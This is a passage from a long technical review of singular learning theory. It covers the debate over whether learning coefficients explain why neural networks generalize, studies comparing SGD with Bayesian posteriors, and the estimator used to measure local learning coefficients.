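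The learner is still biased toward x⁴ because of its prior. If every parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, the prior puts about 17 times as much probability near x⁴ as near 1, where "near" means that all five coefficients are within 0.1 of the right values. This happens because a product of five numbers is much more often close to 0 than close to 1. One data point that both functions fit hardly changes this factor, but it falls to about 3 if the parameters range from −10 to 10. In the free energy, this preference is part of the bounded term, which singular learning theory usually leaves out. Murfet told Filan that this term was not negligible in experiments on a small network with the amounts of data used.

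So the example fails as a claim about learning coefficients, but a small change produces one that works. Take

f(x) = u³ + v·x⁴,

again with varied inputs. Around the function 1, where u = 1 and v = 0, the loss rises as a square in both directions and λ is 1. Around x⁴, where u = 0 and v = 1, moving u by 0.1 changes the prediction by only 0.001. The loss rises as u⁶ in that direction, which contributes 1/6 instead of 1/2, so λ is 2/3. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient, and a Bayesian learner with n examples has an expected error of 2/(3n) when the truth is x⁴ and 1/n when it is 1.

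In that model the two functions never compete as equally accurate answers with different coefficients. In the following one they do, if every training input is x = 1:

f(x) = 1 + s·(x⁴ − 1) + t³ + (1 − s)²·t.

When t = 0, every value of s fits the data perfectly, and moving s from 0 to 1 changes the function from 1 to x⁴. Near s = 0 the loss rises as t², so λ is 1/2. At s = 1 the linear term in t vanishes and λ drops to 1/3. The posterior odds of a small region around x⁴ against one around 1 therefore grow as n^(1/6), or tenfold for a million times more data. Singular learning theory describes this learner correctly, and the posterior increasingly favors x⁴ over the simpler constant function. Skalse's general claim is right, although the published polynomial does not demonstrate it.

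### Two questions about generalization

Murfet replied in the comments on Skalse's post by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, given that the Bayesian information criterion would reject it. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalize on the data people care about.

Murfet thought the theory came close to answering the first question. The remaining gaps were whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a trained network, and whether the variance condition holds in practice. Murfet conceded the point on the second question, because the theory had only a few results specific to neural networks and none gave a deep reason why these networks do well on natural data. Murfet wrote that nobody understood what distinguishes neural networks from other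 singular models, or what "natural" means here.

Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that the first question was never very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model. That understates the answer's value, since many statisticians did treat a large parameter count as a reason to expect poor predictions. But the answer applies equally to u³ + v·x⁴, so it cannot explain what is special about neural networks.

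Murfet did claim some progress on the second question. For a single weight setting drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is

L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where L0 is roughly the lowest loss available in the region and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses of individual settings vary across the posterior. The question of why networks do well on natural data then becomes why L0, λ and ν are small for them. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial, but considered the parameter–function map a better place to look for the answer.

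Murfet also called the complaint about messaging fair, having met people at a workshop in Berkeley and elsewhere who believed the theory had settled the second question. At the time, Murfet thought the theory was mainly valuable for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training. Skalse had also allowed for this, expecting the theory to be more useful than the parameter–function map for understanding sudden changes such as grokking, where a network starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data.

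### What the coefficient measures if not simplicity

The descriptive complexity K(f), also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits needed to write a function down from scratch. Murfet interprets λ as roughly the number of bits needed to halve a learner's excess loss. Suppose the learner has a weight setting with excess loss below ε and wants one with excess loss below ε/2. By the volume law, and ignoring multiplicity, a fraction of about 2^(−λ) of the settings below ε are also below ε/2. Picking them out therefore takes about λ bits, as does each further halving.

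In the model u³ + v·x⁴, halving the excess loss ten times, which reduces it about a thousandfold, takes 10 bits for the function 1 and 6.7 bits for x⁴. The bits needed to get near either function in the first place enter only the bounded term. Murfet therefore argues that low-λ solutions win because improving them takes fewer bits, and rejects the common explanation that they win because they occupy large regions.

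Even computer programs of the same length can have different coefficients λ. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) considers a machine that sometimes misreads the symbols of the program it is running. Normally, a bit that the program uses adds 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of that bit, the bit adds at most 1/(s + 2), which is 1/4 for s = 2. Between two programs of the same length, the posterior therefore favors the one that corrects these errors.

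This answers Skalse's claim that the machinery is superfluous once one assumes a bias toward simple functions. Explaining why networks favor simple functions doesn't require λ, but predicting how a preference depends on the amount of data does, because the 2^(−K) law covers only the odds before any data arrive.

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob defended the theory similarly, comparing it to the law that light takes the fastest path through a medium, which is informative even though the fastest path need not be the simplest. He argued that predictions about λ concern the loss landscape, so a mismatch with some other notion of complexity does not count against them. Skalse accepted that the theorems are hard to prove but denied that they reveal much about actual networks, because they imply nothing about a network's behavior on new inputs without the parameter–function map.

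Another commenter argued that a case where λ and description length disagree counts against singular learning theory only if real networks learn the function with the short description. If they learned the low-λ function instead, singular learning theory would be the better theory of them. Skalse answered that networks do typically learn functions with short descriptions, since otherwise they would not generalize, and that a function has a λ only relative to an architecture. Both replies are reasonable, but they do not settle the matter, because if the two measures usually agree in neural networks, as Skalse believes, then the success of neural networks is not evidence for one over the other.

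### Deriving the link for neural networks

Hoogland replied to Skalse that the polynomial is a pathological case, because its symmetries are much the same at every setting of the parameters. Networks also have symmetries that depend on the function they compute. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces, and each neuron contributes a kink with a position and a change of slope. If two neighboring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can change without affecting the output. A kink that is needed to fit the data must have a particular position and change of slope, and these two conditions add 1 to λ. A kink that has vanished, but whose position is still inside the range of the inputs, only needs its change of slope to be zero, which adds 1/2. The function with fewer pieces therefore has the lower λ.

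Hoogland also argued that only relative coefficients matter, because an architecture might shift λ by a constant, much as the choice of programming language can shift Kolmogorov complexity. This is a fair response to the polynomial example, where λ is 5/2 for every function and the relative coefficients are all zero. But subtracting a constant cannot change which of two functions in the same model has the lower coefficient, so the argument does not answer the u³ + v·x⁴ example. Skalse agreed that simpler functions probably have more of this freedom in neural networks, but repeated that this is not true of other parameterizations.

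A commenter made the link more definite by considering a wide network that learns from data generated by a narrower one. A spare neuron in the wide network can be idle, or it can have the same incoming weights as a useful neuron, with the output split between the two. In either case, the weights of the best solutions can change in extra directions without worsening the fit.

In a tanh network with ten inputs, one output and no biases, each hidden neuron has 11 weights, so a model with four hidden neurons has d = 44 weights. If the data come from a four-neuron network that no smaller network can reproduce, λ = d/2 = 22. If they come from a three-neuron network, the fourth neuron adds only one condition, that its output weight be zero, so λ is at most (33 + 1)/2 = 17. For a model with 100 neurons and the same three-neuron data, d/2 is 550, but λ is at most (33 + 97)/2 = 65. Each neuron added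 to the model raises d/2 by 5.5 but this upper bound by only 0.5.

This argument does derive a kind of simplicity from the theory, measured by the number of neurons needed. Skalse asked whether it amounts to assuming that the network's bias matches human expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe well how the world generates data. Skalse considered the two assumptions equivalent if networks favor functions that small networks can express.

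The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because any theory of generalization needs some assumption about the data. Skalse needs one too, and said in the comments that real-world problems are assumed to come mostly from functions with short descriptions. The narrow-network argument adds a reason why the learner favors simple functions, at least if the learner is Bayesian and simplicity is measured by how few neurons a function needs. It does not show that photographs or sentences come from anything like a narrow network, and functions that need few neurons are not the same as functions with short programs. A program that repeats one step a thousand times is short, but a network without loops may need many neurons to imitate it.

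Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. Another commenter noted that the upper limit in the 2^(−K) law follows for almost any parameter–function map that is easy to describe, including maps that produce polynomials. Neither Skalse's account nor singular learning theory had explained why neural networks underweight fewer of the useful simple functions than polynomials do.

Later work on the connection ran into the same difficulty. *From SLT to AIT* (2025), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, derives a bound on a Bayesian learner's total prediction error that holds for any amount of data and does not require the examples to come from a single source. The learner's total error exceeds that of any good weight setting by at most a small amount per example, plus a one-time penalty in bits. That penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the whole prior volume and the volume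 of settings that make nearly the same predictions. Replacing it with the length of a program requires showing that the architecture can run arbitrary programs efficiently. The post notes that a family of polynomials also meets its definition of a neural network, and expresses doubt that such a family would behave like a collection of programs. Even for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the proof turned out harder than expected, because weights that a program does not use can still interfere with it. So simplicity in the sense of short programs has to come from the architecture, as Skalse said.

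### Whether classical theory already covers the limit

Skalse made a separate objection to the theory's reliance on infinite data, namely that generalization in that limit is not mysterious. The classical result uses the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For yes-or-no labels, a learner that minimizes training error comes within ε of the best achievable error, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of examples is of order

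(D/ε²)·(1 + log(1/δ)).

As long as D is finite, enough data will therefore make any such learner generalize. In a related comment under Hoogland's post, Vinayak Pathak argued that redundant parameters were never a problem for classical theory, because the VC dimension depends on the functions a model can express and not on a count of its parameters. Hoogland conceded that the complaint about counting parameters applies to the Bayesian information criterion and not to VC theory.

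But the classical result is a worst-case bound, which makes it very weak for large networks. Zhang and colleagues' network fitted random labels on 50,000 images, which suggests that D is at least of that order. If D is 50,000 and ε = 0.1, D/ε² is five million, a hundred times the size of the training set. The bound is also the same for true and random labels. Forré contrasts it with λ/n, an average-case result that depends on the true distribution.

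The difference shows up even in a tiny model. If the ranges of the parameters match, u³ + v·x⁴ and u + v·x⁴ express the same functions, so any quantity that depends only on the class of functions is the same for both. But when the true function is x⁴, the expected Bayesian error is 2/(3n) for the first and 1/n for the second. Classical theory already explains why the error goes to zero, as Skalse says, but it does not give the rate for a particular target and parameterization.

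Skalse also doubted that crossings of flat valleys dominate the posterior outside the idealized setting, and gave the loss min(|x|, |y|) as a counterexample. Both this loss and x²y² are lowest along the two axes, which cross at the origin. With weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of one millionth, half of the near-best settings for x²y² have both coordinates within 0.14 of the crossing, compared with about 14% for min(|x|, |y|). The difference arises because min(|x|, |y|) has kinks, so it is not analytic and Watanabe's theorems do not apply to it.

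ReLU networks also have kinks, which Hoogland described in his post as seemingly unimportant. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post favorably as an introduction, disagreed. She argued that replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the scaling symmetry and probably make λ harder to compute. She speculated that tropical geometry, the study of piecewise-linear shapes, might allow a version of the theory that applies directly to ReLU networks.

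Both sides agree that the interesting case is a large network with limited data. Skalse said that classical theory is adequate only when there are enough examples to outweigh the learner's bias. Murfet said that it is an empirical question whether the asymptotic formulas hold at a given sample size n, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy network. Vaintrob at first expected realistic networks to be close enough to the infinite-data limit, but later warned in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the errors with finite data could be enormous in models with many parameters.

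## From Bayesian posteriors to networks trained by gradient descent

The free energy formula and the λ/n law describe Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights, as the amount of data grows. SGD follows a single path, on a fixed set of examples and for a limited number of steps, and it can end up in a region simply because it started nearby. The posterior doesn't depend on a starting point or a path, so Watanabe's theorems don't guarantee that SGD tends to find the same solutions.

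### When SGD's noise imitates a posterior

The usual argument for a connection relies on the noise from small batches. Take the equation for SGD with learning rate η and batch size S, and suppose that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. If training runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights at w settles down to

p(w) ∝ exp(−2S·L(w)/(η·σ²)).

With a flat prior, a Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−n·L(w)), where n is the number of training examples. It matches the distribution that this kind of SGD samples from if 2S/(ησ²) equals n. With a batch size S of 32, a learning rate η of 0.01 and σ² = 1, 2S/(ησ²) is 6,400 regardless of the size of the training set. This kind of SGD therefore samples from a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, depending on the engineer's choice of η and S.

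Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out a correspondence between SGD and Bayesian inference. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out that this correspondence requires the loss to be quadratic around its minimum, which rules out the singular minima that matter here.

In practice, the noise also varies by direction. If the loss curves a hundred times less in one direction than in another, the posterior is ten times wider in the flatter direction. But near a minimum, the noise is often roughly proportional to the curvature, so the flatter direction also gets a hundred times less noise variance. The weaker restoring force and the weaker noise cancel, and SGD spreads equally far in both directions. The extra volume that gives a flat region its weight in the posterior then has no effect on where SGD spends its time.

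### Counting the functions that SGD finds

One way around these difficulties is to ignore the training dynamics and count outcomes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) trained the same network up to a million times from different random starts and recorded which function it learned each time. They then compared how often each function appeared with its probability under a Bayesian posterior.

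In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. It trained on 10,000 images until it first got all of them right. Mingard and colleagues identified the function it had learned by its answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label those images.

They used a Gaussian process for the posterior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it exactly describes a Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers. With squared-error loss, they could sample from it directly, and they drew a million samples.

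The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although an average function has a probability of only 10^−30. The two samples shared 913 functions, which covered 99.96% of the posterior's probability and 97.70% of SGD's. The neural tangent kernel did worse, missing functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

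The agreement was similar for clothing images, film reviews and a small radar dataset, and for several variants of SGD, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Mingard and colleagues took this as support for the parameter–function map account, in which the optimizer has only second-order effects.

The agreement between SGD and the posterior is less surprising than the number of functions suggests. The average network made fewer than two mistakes on the 100 test images, and Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of any labeling is therefore close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. If SGD and the posterior tend to get the same few images wrong, they will automatically agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions.

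The second-order effects can also be large. With Adam and a different loss, the average test error was 1.13% for a batch size of 32 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size reduced the error to 2.14%. The posterior in these experiments includes neither batch size nor learning rate, so it cannot explain why the error more than doubled at the larger batch size.

Critics have objected that the Gaussian process predicts less well than the trained network, so the network's resemblance to it cannot explain why the network does well. The errors that Mingard and colleagues report do not settle this, because the Gaussian process had a lower error than SGD on the digits (1.61% against 1.88%) but a higher error than Adam on the radar data (5.41% against 4.59%).

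A related worry is that an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn new internal features. One reply is that the Gaussian process is used only to estimate how much weight space each function occupies. But this estimate may be poor for narrower networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention that another group found larger differences when it sampled the posteriors of finite networks.

The posterior and SGD agreed much less when the task was harder to learn. Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and compared the two methods' answers on 50 test images. The average error was 5.80% for the posterior and 13.4% for SGD. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so about three quarters of SGD runs ended at a function that never appeared in the posterior sample.

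Their explanation relies on basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If some functions occupy vastly more weight space than others, their basins will usually be larger too, whatever the details of the optimizer. With random labels, the differences in volume are smaller, so those details matter more. This argument does not require SGD to reach a steady state, which is an advantage because training stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data.

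Mingard and colleagues did not measure the learning coefficient, so none of this tests it. When they increased the data from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the most probable functions became more probable by several orders of magnitude. The parameter–function map account allows this result, although it resembles the data-dependent preference that singular learning theory predicts. A function in their setup is a labeling of the training and test images together, so adding training images changes which functions are being compared.

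### Landscapes where SGD gets stuck

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Macé, 2024) used models so small that the posterior is easy to compute. Each model predicts Q(w)·x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The true output is zero plus noise, so the excess loss is proportional to Q(w)². A minimum is degenerate if the loss there is flat to second order in at least one direction.

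The first one-weight experiment used the loss (w + w0)²(w − w0)⁴, which has an ordinary minimum at −w0, where λ is 1/2, and a degenerate one at w0, where λ is 1/4. The 10,000 runs started at random points between the two minima, with w0 = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps, almost every run had moved to the degenerate minimum, which the posterior also favors.

A simpler explanation for this match may be that the ordinary minimum is too sharp for the step size. The stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, is 200 here. Under Corlouer and Macé's gradient formula, the sharpness of the ordinary minimum is 2(2w0)⁴, or about 336, so even noiseless training would leave it. The sharpness crosses 200 at w0 ≈ 1.58, and Corlouer and Macé observed escapes only above about 1.6. Also consistent with this explanation, they found that sharpness and learning rate affected the escape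 rate much more than batch size did, and that the height of the barrier between the minima mattered less than sharpness.

They then made both minima degenerate, with the loss (w − w0)⁶(w + w0)⁴, so that λ is 1/6 at w0 and 1/4 at −w0. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at w0, but no run that started near −w0 left. The posterior odds favoring w0 also grow only as n^(1/12) here, so making them ten times larger takes a trillion times as much data.

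A barrier separates the minima in these examples, so the result might only mean that SGD is bad at crossing barriers. The two-weight examples remove the barrier. In the first, the loss is

(w1² + w2²)²·w1².

Every point on the line w1 = 0 is a minimum, and λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line. Runs that started on the line moved toward the origin, as the posterior does, but they had not reached it after 5,000 steps, and their distribution still looked different from the posterior.

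Replacing the last factor with w1⁴ gives

(w1² + w2²)²·w1⁴,

which has the same line of minima and no barrier along it. This time the runs stopped when they got near the line, and their distance from the origin stayed constant. The posterior gradually concentrated at the origin, while SGD's final positions stayed spread out along the whole line.

The noise explains the difference. A training example with input x and random error e contributes a gradient of −∇Q·x·e wherever Q = 0. In the first landscape, Q is (w1² + w2²)·w1, and its slope across the line is w2². Batches therefore keep pushing the weights off the line, where the loss slopes toward the origin. In the second, Q is (w1² + w2²)·w1², whose slope is zero everywhere on the line, so both the average gradient and the noise vanish there and the weights don't move.

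In Corlouer and Macé's second landscape, the volume law gives λ = 1/4 both at the origin and along the line. Only the multiplicity differs, 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior's weight on the origin relative to the rest of the line grows only with log n. They present the landscape as a case where SGD fails to find the most degenerate point. The experiment shows that SGD and the posterior can behave differently without a barrier, but it does not show SGD ending up at a point with a higher learning coefficient instead of one with a lower coefficient. The one-weight example does show this, although the barrier there contributes.

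The noise vanishes here much as it does in the stochastic collapse that Chen and colleagues described. Vanishing noise can trap SGD at simple solutions, such as those with dead neurons, but it can trap SGD just as well at weights with a higher λ than some other solution.

It is hard to know how often this situation arises in real networks. Corlouer and Macé note that their models are linear in the input, unlike neural networks, and that large language models are usually not trained to convergence. Points where every direction is degenerate may also be much rarer in a network with millions of weights than in a model with two.

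### SGD as slow diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker developed a theory for larger networks. They treat SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material. The pores are regions of low loss, and λ describes how much room they contain.

A particle in ordinary Brownian motion gets √10, or 3.2, times farther from its starting point if it has ten times longer to move. Weights late in training usually move more slowly. In the theory, the distance R after t steps follows

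R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD spreads through the volume it can reach. Brownian motion has d_walk = 2, and a higher d_walk means slower movement. If d_s stays the same, a higher λ raises d_walk and so slows the weights down.

Over short distances, if diffusion is equally fast in all degenerate directions, the theory also gives the time SGD needs to cross a region as proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerated excess loss. With ε = 0.01, a region where λ is 1 takes ten times longer to cross than one where λ is 1.5, other things being equal. SGD would then spend more time in regions with low λ because it takes longer to leave them.

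Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the theory on small language models, image networks and many networks trained on handwritten digits. The distance the weights moved closely followed a power law in training time. For a language model with a million parameters, they estimated λ = 32 and found a growth exponent of 0.33, so ten times more training moves the weights about 2.1 times farther. For ResNet18, an image network, they estimated λ = 72 and found an exponent of 0.004, so ten times more training moves the weights only about 1% farther.

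These fits don't test the formula for d_walk, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by multiplying the measured growth exponent by 2λ, and any power law would then satisfy the formula. They also report that d_s is never larger than λ, as the theory predicts. But since d_s is 2λ times the exponent, this is equivalent to the exponent being at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ. The data therefore confirm only that the weights move no faster than Brownian motion, which earlier studies had also found.

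When the digit networks were trained with large batches and low learning rates, the average learning coefficient correlated strongly with the total distance the weights moved. This evidence is more direct because the correlation does not depend on the diffusion model.

The link to Bayesian learning comes from the steady state. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the theory gives

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

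if the friction constant in their equation is set to 1. D is the speed of diffusion, and ξ is a length scale over which the theory averages out small details of the landscape. Raising this distribution to the power mD, where m is the number of training examples, and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD is then "almost Bayesian", with a temperature that depends on how freely it can move.

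To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, which samples weights by adding random noise to gradient descent. They then sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and SGLD landed in each one. SGD favored one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After they tempered the SGD distribution with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.009.

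How impressive that number is depends on ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking how different values changed the divergence between the observed SGD distribution and the one the theory predicts. When there are few clusters, adjusting a single exponent can make two distributions match closely. Suppose SGD lands in two clusters 80% and 20% of the time. Raising both shares to the power 1/2 and rescaling gives 67% and 33%, and other powers would give any other split in which the first cluster stays larger.

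The value of ξ also determines how λ affects the result. For ξ = 2, raising d_walk from 3 to 4 lowers D from 0.5 to 0.25. For ξ = 0.5, the same change raises D from 2 to 4, and for ξ = 1 it has no effect. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the formula to mean that a low λ makes diffusion faster, which requires ξ above 1, but they used a value below 1 in the test. A stronger test would be to choose ξ from one set of runs and then predict the shares in networks with a different λ.

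The steady-state formula also describes only how SGD spreads within a region of roughly constant λ, while singular learning theory's distinctive prediction compares regions with different λ. The solutions SGD found did cluster at low values of λ, but sharpness or the starting weights could also explain this.

The theory assumes large batches and does not cover Adam, which can have several spectral dimensions in a single run. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to "vanilla SGD" and a steady state "if it exists".

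### A drift toward more singular solutions

*My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that SGD would be drawn to broad basins in general, but finds no reason why it would be drawn to the special points where several of them cross. Earlier mathematical results do not supply one. Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that SGD drifts toward flatter minima along a smooth valley whose walls rise quadratically in every direction across it, but λ is the same everywhere in such a valley. Their theorem therefore supports the flatness account but does not show what SGD does where λ changes.

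Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied that case. The weights follow

dX = −β∇V dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss, dB is noise of equal strength in all directions, and β is 1/η. For a small learning rate β is large, and weights that start at zero loss stay very close to it. The question is how they move along the set of perfect solutions.

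The function V = x1^(2k1)·x2^(2k2) is zero on both axes. For k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, it is x1⁴x2², and its learning coefficient is 1/2 on the horizontal axis, where x2 = 0, and 1/4 on the vertical axis, where x1 = 0. Suppose the weights start on the horizontal axis at x1 = 1.

1. The loss rises steeply if x2 moves away from zero, so x2 fluctuates rapidly in a narrow valley while x1 hardly changes.
2. These fluctuations keep the average of βV at 1/(2k2), which is 1/2, wherever x1 is.
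3. The force on x1 is −β·∂V/∂x1, which equals −(2k1/x1)·βV. Inserting the average gives −(k1/k2)/x1, or −2/x1.

The noise in x2 therefore pushes x1 toward zero, even though the loss is zero all along the axis. The push is 2 at x1 = 1 and 20 at x1 = 0.1. Equivalently, the valley's width is proportional to 1/x1², so random motion carries the weights toward the wide end.

When x1 reaches zero, the weights are on the vertical axis, where λ is lower. The valley around that axis also widens toward the origin, but the push toward the origin is only 0.5/x2, which is too weak to hold the weights there. They keep moving along the vertical axis, through the origin and out again, and never return to the horizontal axis.

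If k1 and k2 are equal, both axes have the same λ. The push is then 1/x1, and the weights move to the origin, which has the same λ but a higher multiplicity, and stop there. The chain with one hidden neuron and loss w1²w2² behaves this way.

Larsson's theorem extends this picture to any analytic loss. It divides the perfect solutions into sets with the same λ and multiplicity and gives the motion within each set. The weights can leave a set only by reaching a more singular one, with a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher multiplicity. This suggests that they move through increasingly singular sets until they reach the most singular one connected to the start by a continuous path of perfect solutions. A posterior assigns probability across all regions, so it can favor a solution that this process never reaches.

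Larsson proves that certain energy expressions, which characterize the motion, converge as β grows, but does not prove that the random paths themselves converge. Joining the motion on different sets into one process also remains open. The theorem requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It concerns the training loss on a fixed set of examples, while Watanabe's learning coefficient describes the loss averaged over the true data distribution as the number of examples grows.

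Equal noise is the most important assumption for SGD, as the landscapes of Corlouer and Macé show. Near its line of minima, their second two-weight landscape is approximately w2⁴w1⁴, which is Larsson's example with k1 = k2 = 2. The weights should move to the origin with a push of 1/w2 if the noise is equal, but they did not move under the noise from actual batches.

Even in the landscape where SGD did move toward the origin, the push differs from the one equal noise would produce. The loss there is approximately w2⁴w1² near the line. Batch noise keeps the average of w1² about constant, so the push on w2 is proportional to w2³. Halving the distance to the origin makes the push eight times weaker, whereas with equal noise it would double. This agrees with the slowdown near the origin that Corlouer and Macé observed. Uneven noise can thus preserve the direction of the drift but make it weaken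 rather than strengthen near the origin, or it can remove the drift altogether.

### What carries over to SGD

The best-supported claim is that SGD tends to find functions that occupy a large part of weight space, at least on easy tasks with clean labels. This is compatible with both singular learning theory and the parameter–function map account, which Mingard and colleagues set out to test. Their results do not favor the learning coefficient over the prior probability of a function.

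A drift toward more singular weights would be more informative. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different local learning coefficients (λ), and the parameter–function map account does not predict which one training reaches. Larsson derives this drift for equal noise, but the toy experiments show that it can fail to occur with batch noise. Flatness theories also predict movement toward the wide parts of a valley, so an experiment would need to find solutions that flatness and λ rank differently.

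The prediction that the odds grow as n^Δλ has the least support for SGD. None of the four studies measured this growth, and the equal-noise model suggests that 2S/(ησ²) would replace n. The odds between equally accurate regions would then grow as (S/η)^Δλ. If Δλ is 2, halving the learning rate would quadruple the odds for the simpler region once training has reached its steady state. More data would matter only by changing the training loss. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, lowering the learning rate makes collapse to a simpler network less likely. The λ/n law for the error does not carry over to SGD either, and Murfet's formula for a single weight setting would apply only if SGD's result were like a random draw from the posterior.

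People who know both theories disagree about how far SGD is from a draw from the Bayesian posterior. Skalse considers the gap small. Murfet wrote that he probably thought it was larger than Skalse did, and Vaintrob called the distinction much more important than many people realize. Vaintrob's example was modular addition (addition on a clock face), where networks that can learn a general rule sometimes memorize the answers instead. Skalse replied that a memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so it should sometimes occur, and asked whether it occurs more often than the posterior implies.

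An experiment on modular addition could answer that question by measuring frequencies. An existing experiment on digits with 20% random labels favors Vaintrob, because most of what SGD found was missing from a posterior sample that should have contained any common function. With clean labels, the same comparison favored Skalse. So the posterior seems to be a good guide to SGD when one small group of functions dominates it, but rival theories based on volume make the same predictions in that case.

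## Measuring the learning coefficient and checking that the theory applies

To test singular learning theory's own predictions, researchers need the learning coefficient λ at the solutions that networks reach. Researchers know exact values for only a few kinds of model, so experiments rely on an estimate, λ̂ (lambda-hat). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard estimator.

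### The estimator

The method moves the weights around at random near a trained solution w* and measures how much the loss rises. It draws weights from a tempered posterior with an added pull toward w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

L is the training loss on n examples, and γ is the strength of the pull. The inverse temperature β is 1 for the ordinary posterior, and a lower β lets the weights wander to higher losses. The estimate is

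λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

This formula follows from the volume law, under which the average excess loss of the samples is about λ/(nβ). For a single weight with loss w², the average is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ is 1/4. Without the pull, both values are correct at every temperature.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that a similar estimate approaches λ with this β as n grows. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so if λ is 100, the sampler has to measure an average loss increase of only 0.0014.

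To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient on a small batch and adds random noise with variance ε:

Δw = (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network and record the loss at the solution w*.
2. Choose the temperature, the pull γ, the step size ε and the number of steps.
3. Run SGLD from w* and discard the early samples. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90%.
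4. Check that the loss of the samples has stopped rising.
5. Average the remaining losses and apply the formula.
6. Check the sampler on a model whose λ is known, tuning the settings again for each size of model.

### How the settings distort the estimate

If the step size is too small, the weights do not get far enough from w* and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make λ̂ too high or crash the run. Lau and colleagues recommend monitoring the acceptance probability, which measures how far the steps depart from exact sampling, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means too much numerical error, so the step size should go down. (Their appendix has the two directions swapped, although its explanation of low acceptance implies this one.)

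Too few steps also make λ̂ too low. Even a slow upward slope in the sampled losses can mean a serious underestimate.

The pull toward w* has to be weak enough for the weights to explore the region around the solution but strong enough to keep them out of neighboring ones, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. If it is too weak, the weights may find a lower loss elsewhere and λ̂ can turn negative. If it is too strong, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss. On a loss that is exactly quadratic, with Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ, the estimate works out to

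λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(nβ)).

Where the loss is close to quadratic over the sampled region, λ̂ is approximately half the effective dimensionality, a flatness measure that roughly counts large Hessian eigenvalues, with the constant α equal to γ/(nβ). Evidence from λ̂ can therefore favor singular learning theory over flatness only where the loss is not close to quadratic.

The formula also assumes that w* is at a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the estimate on a slope with no curvature. If the gradient has length g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and g = 0.1, that is −100, which gives no information about any minimum. Networks in the middle of training are often on such slopes.

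### Calibration on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another, are the main test case because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact learning coefficients.

Two 10-by-10 matrices, W1 and W2, have 200 weights in total, so d/2 is 100. If the target is an invertible matrix, the product W2·W1 has to match all 100 of its entries, and λ is 50. If the target is zero, λ is only 37.5, because W1 can cancel some directions and W2 can cancel the rest. For example, if W1 has rank 5, W2 has only five directions left to cancel.

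Lau and colleagues ran the estimator on 545 random networks of this type, with about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across the whole range, including when SGD had found the solution.

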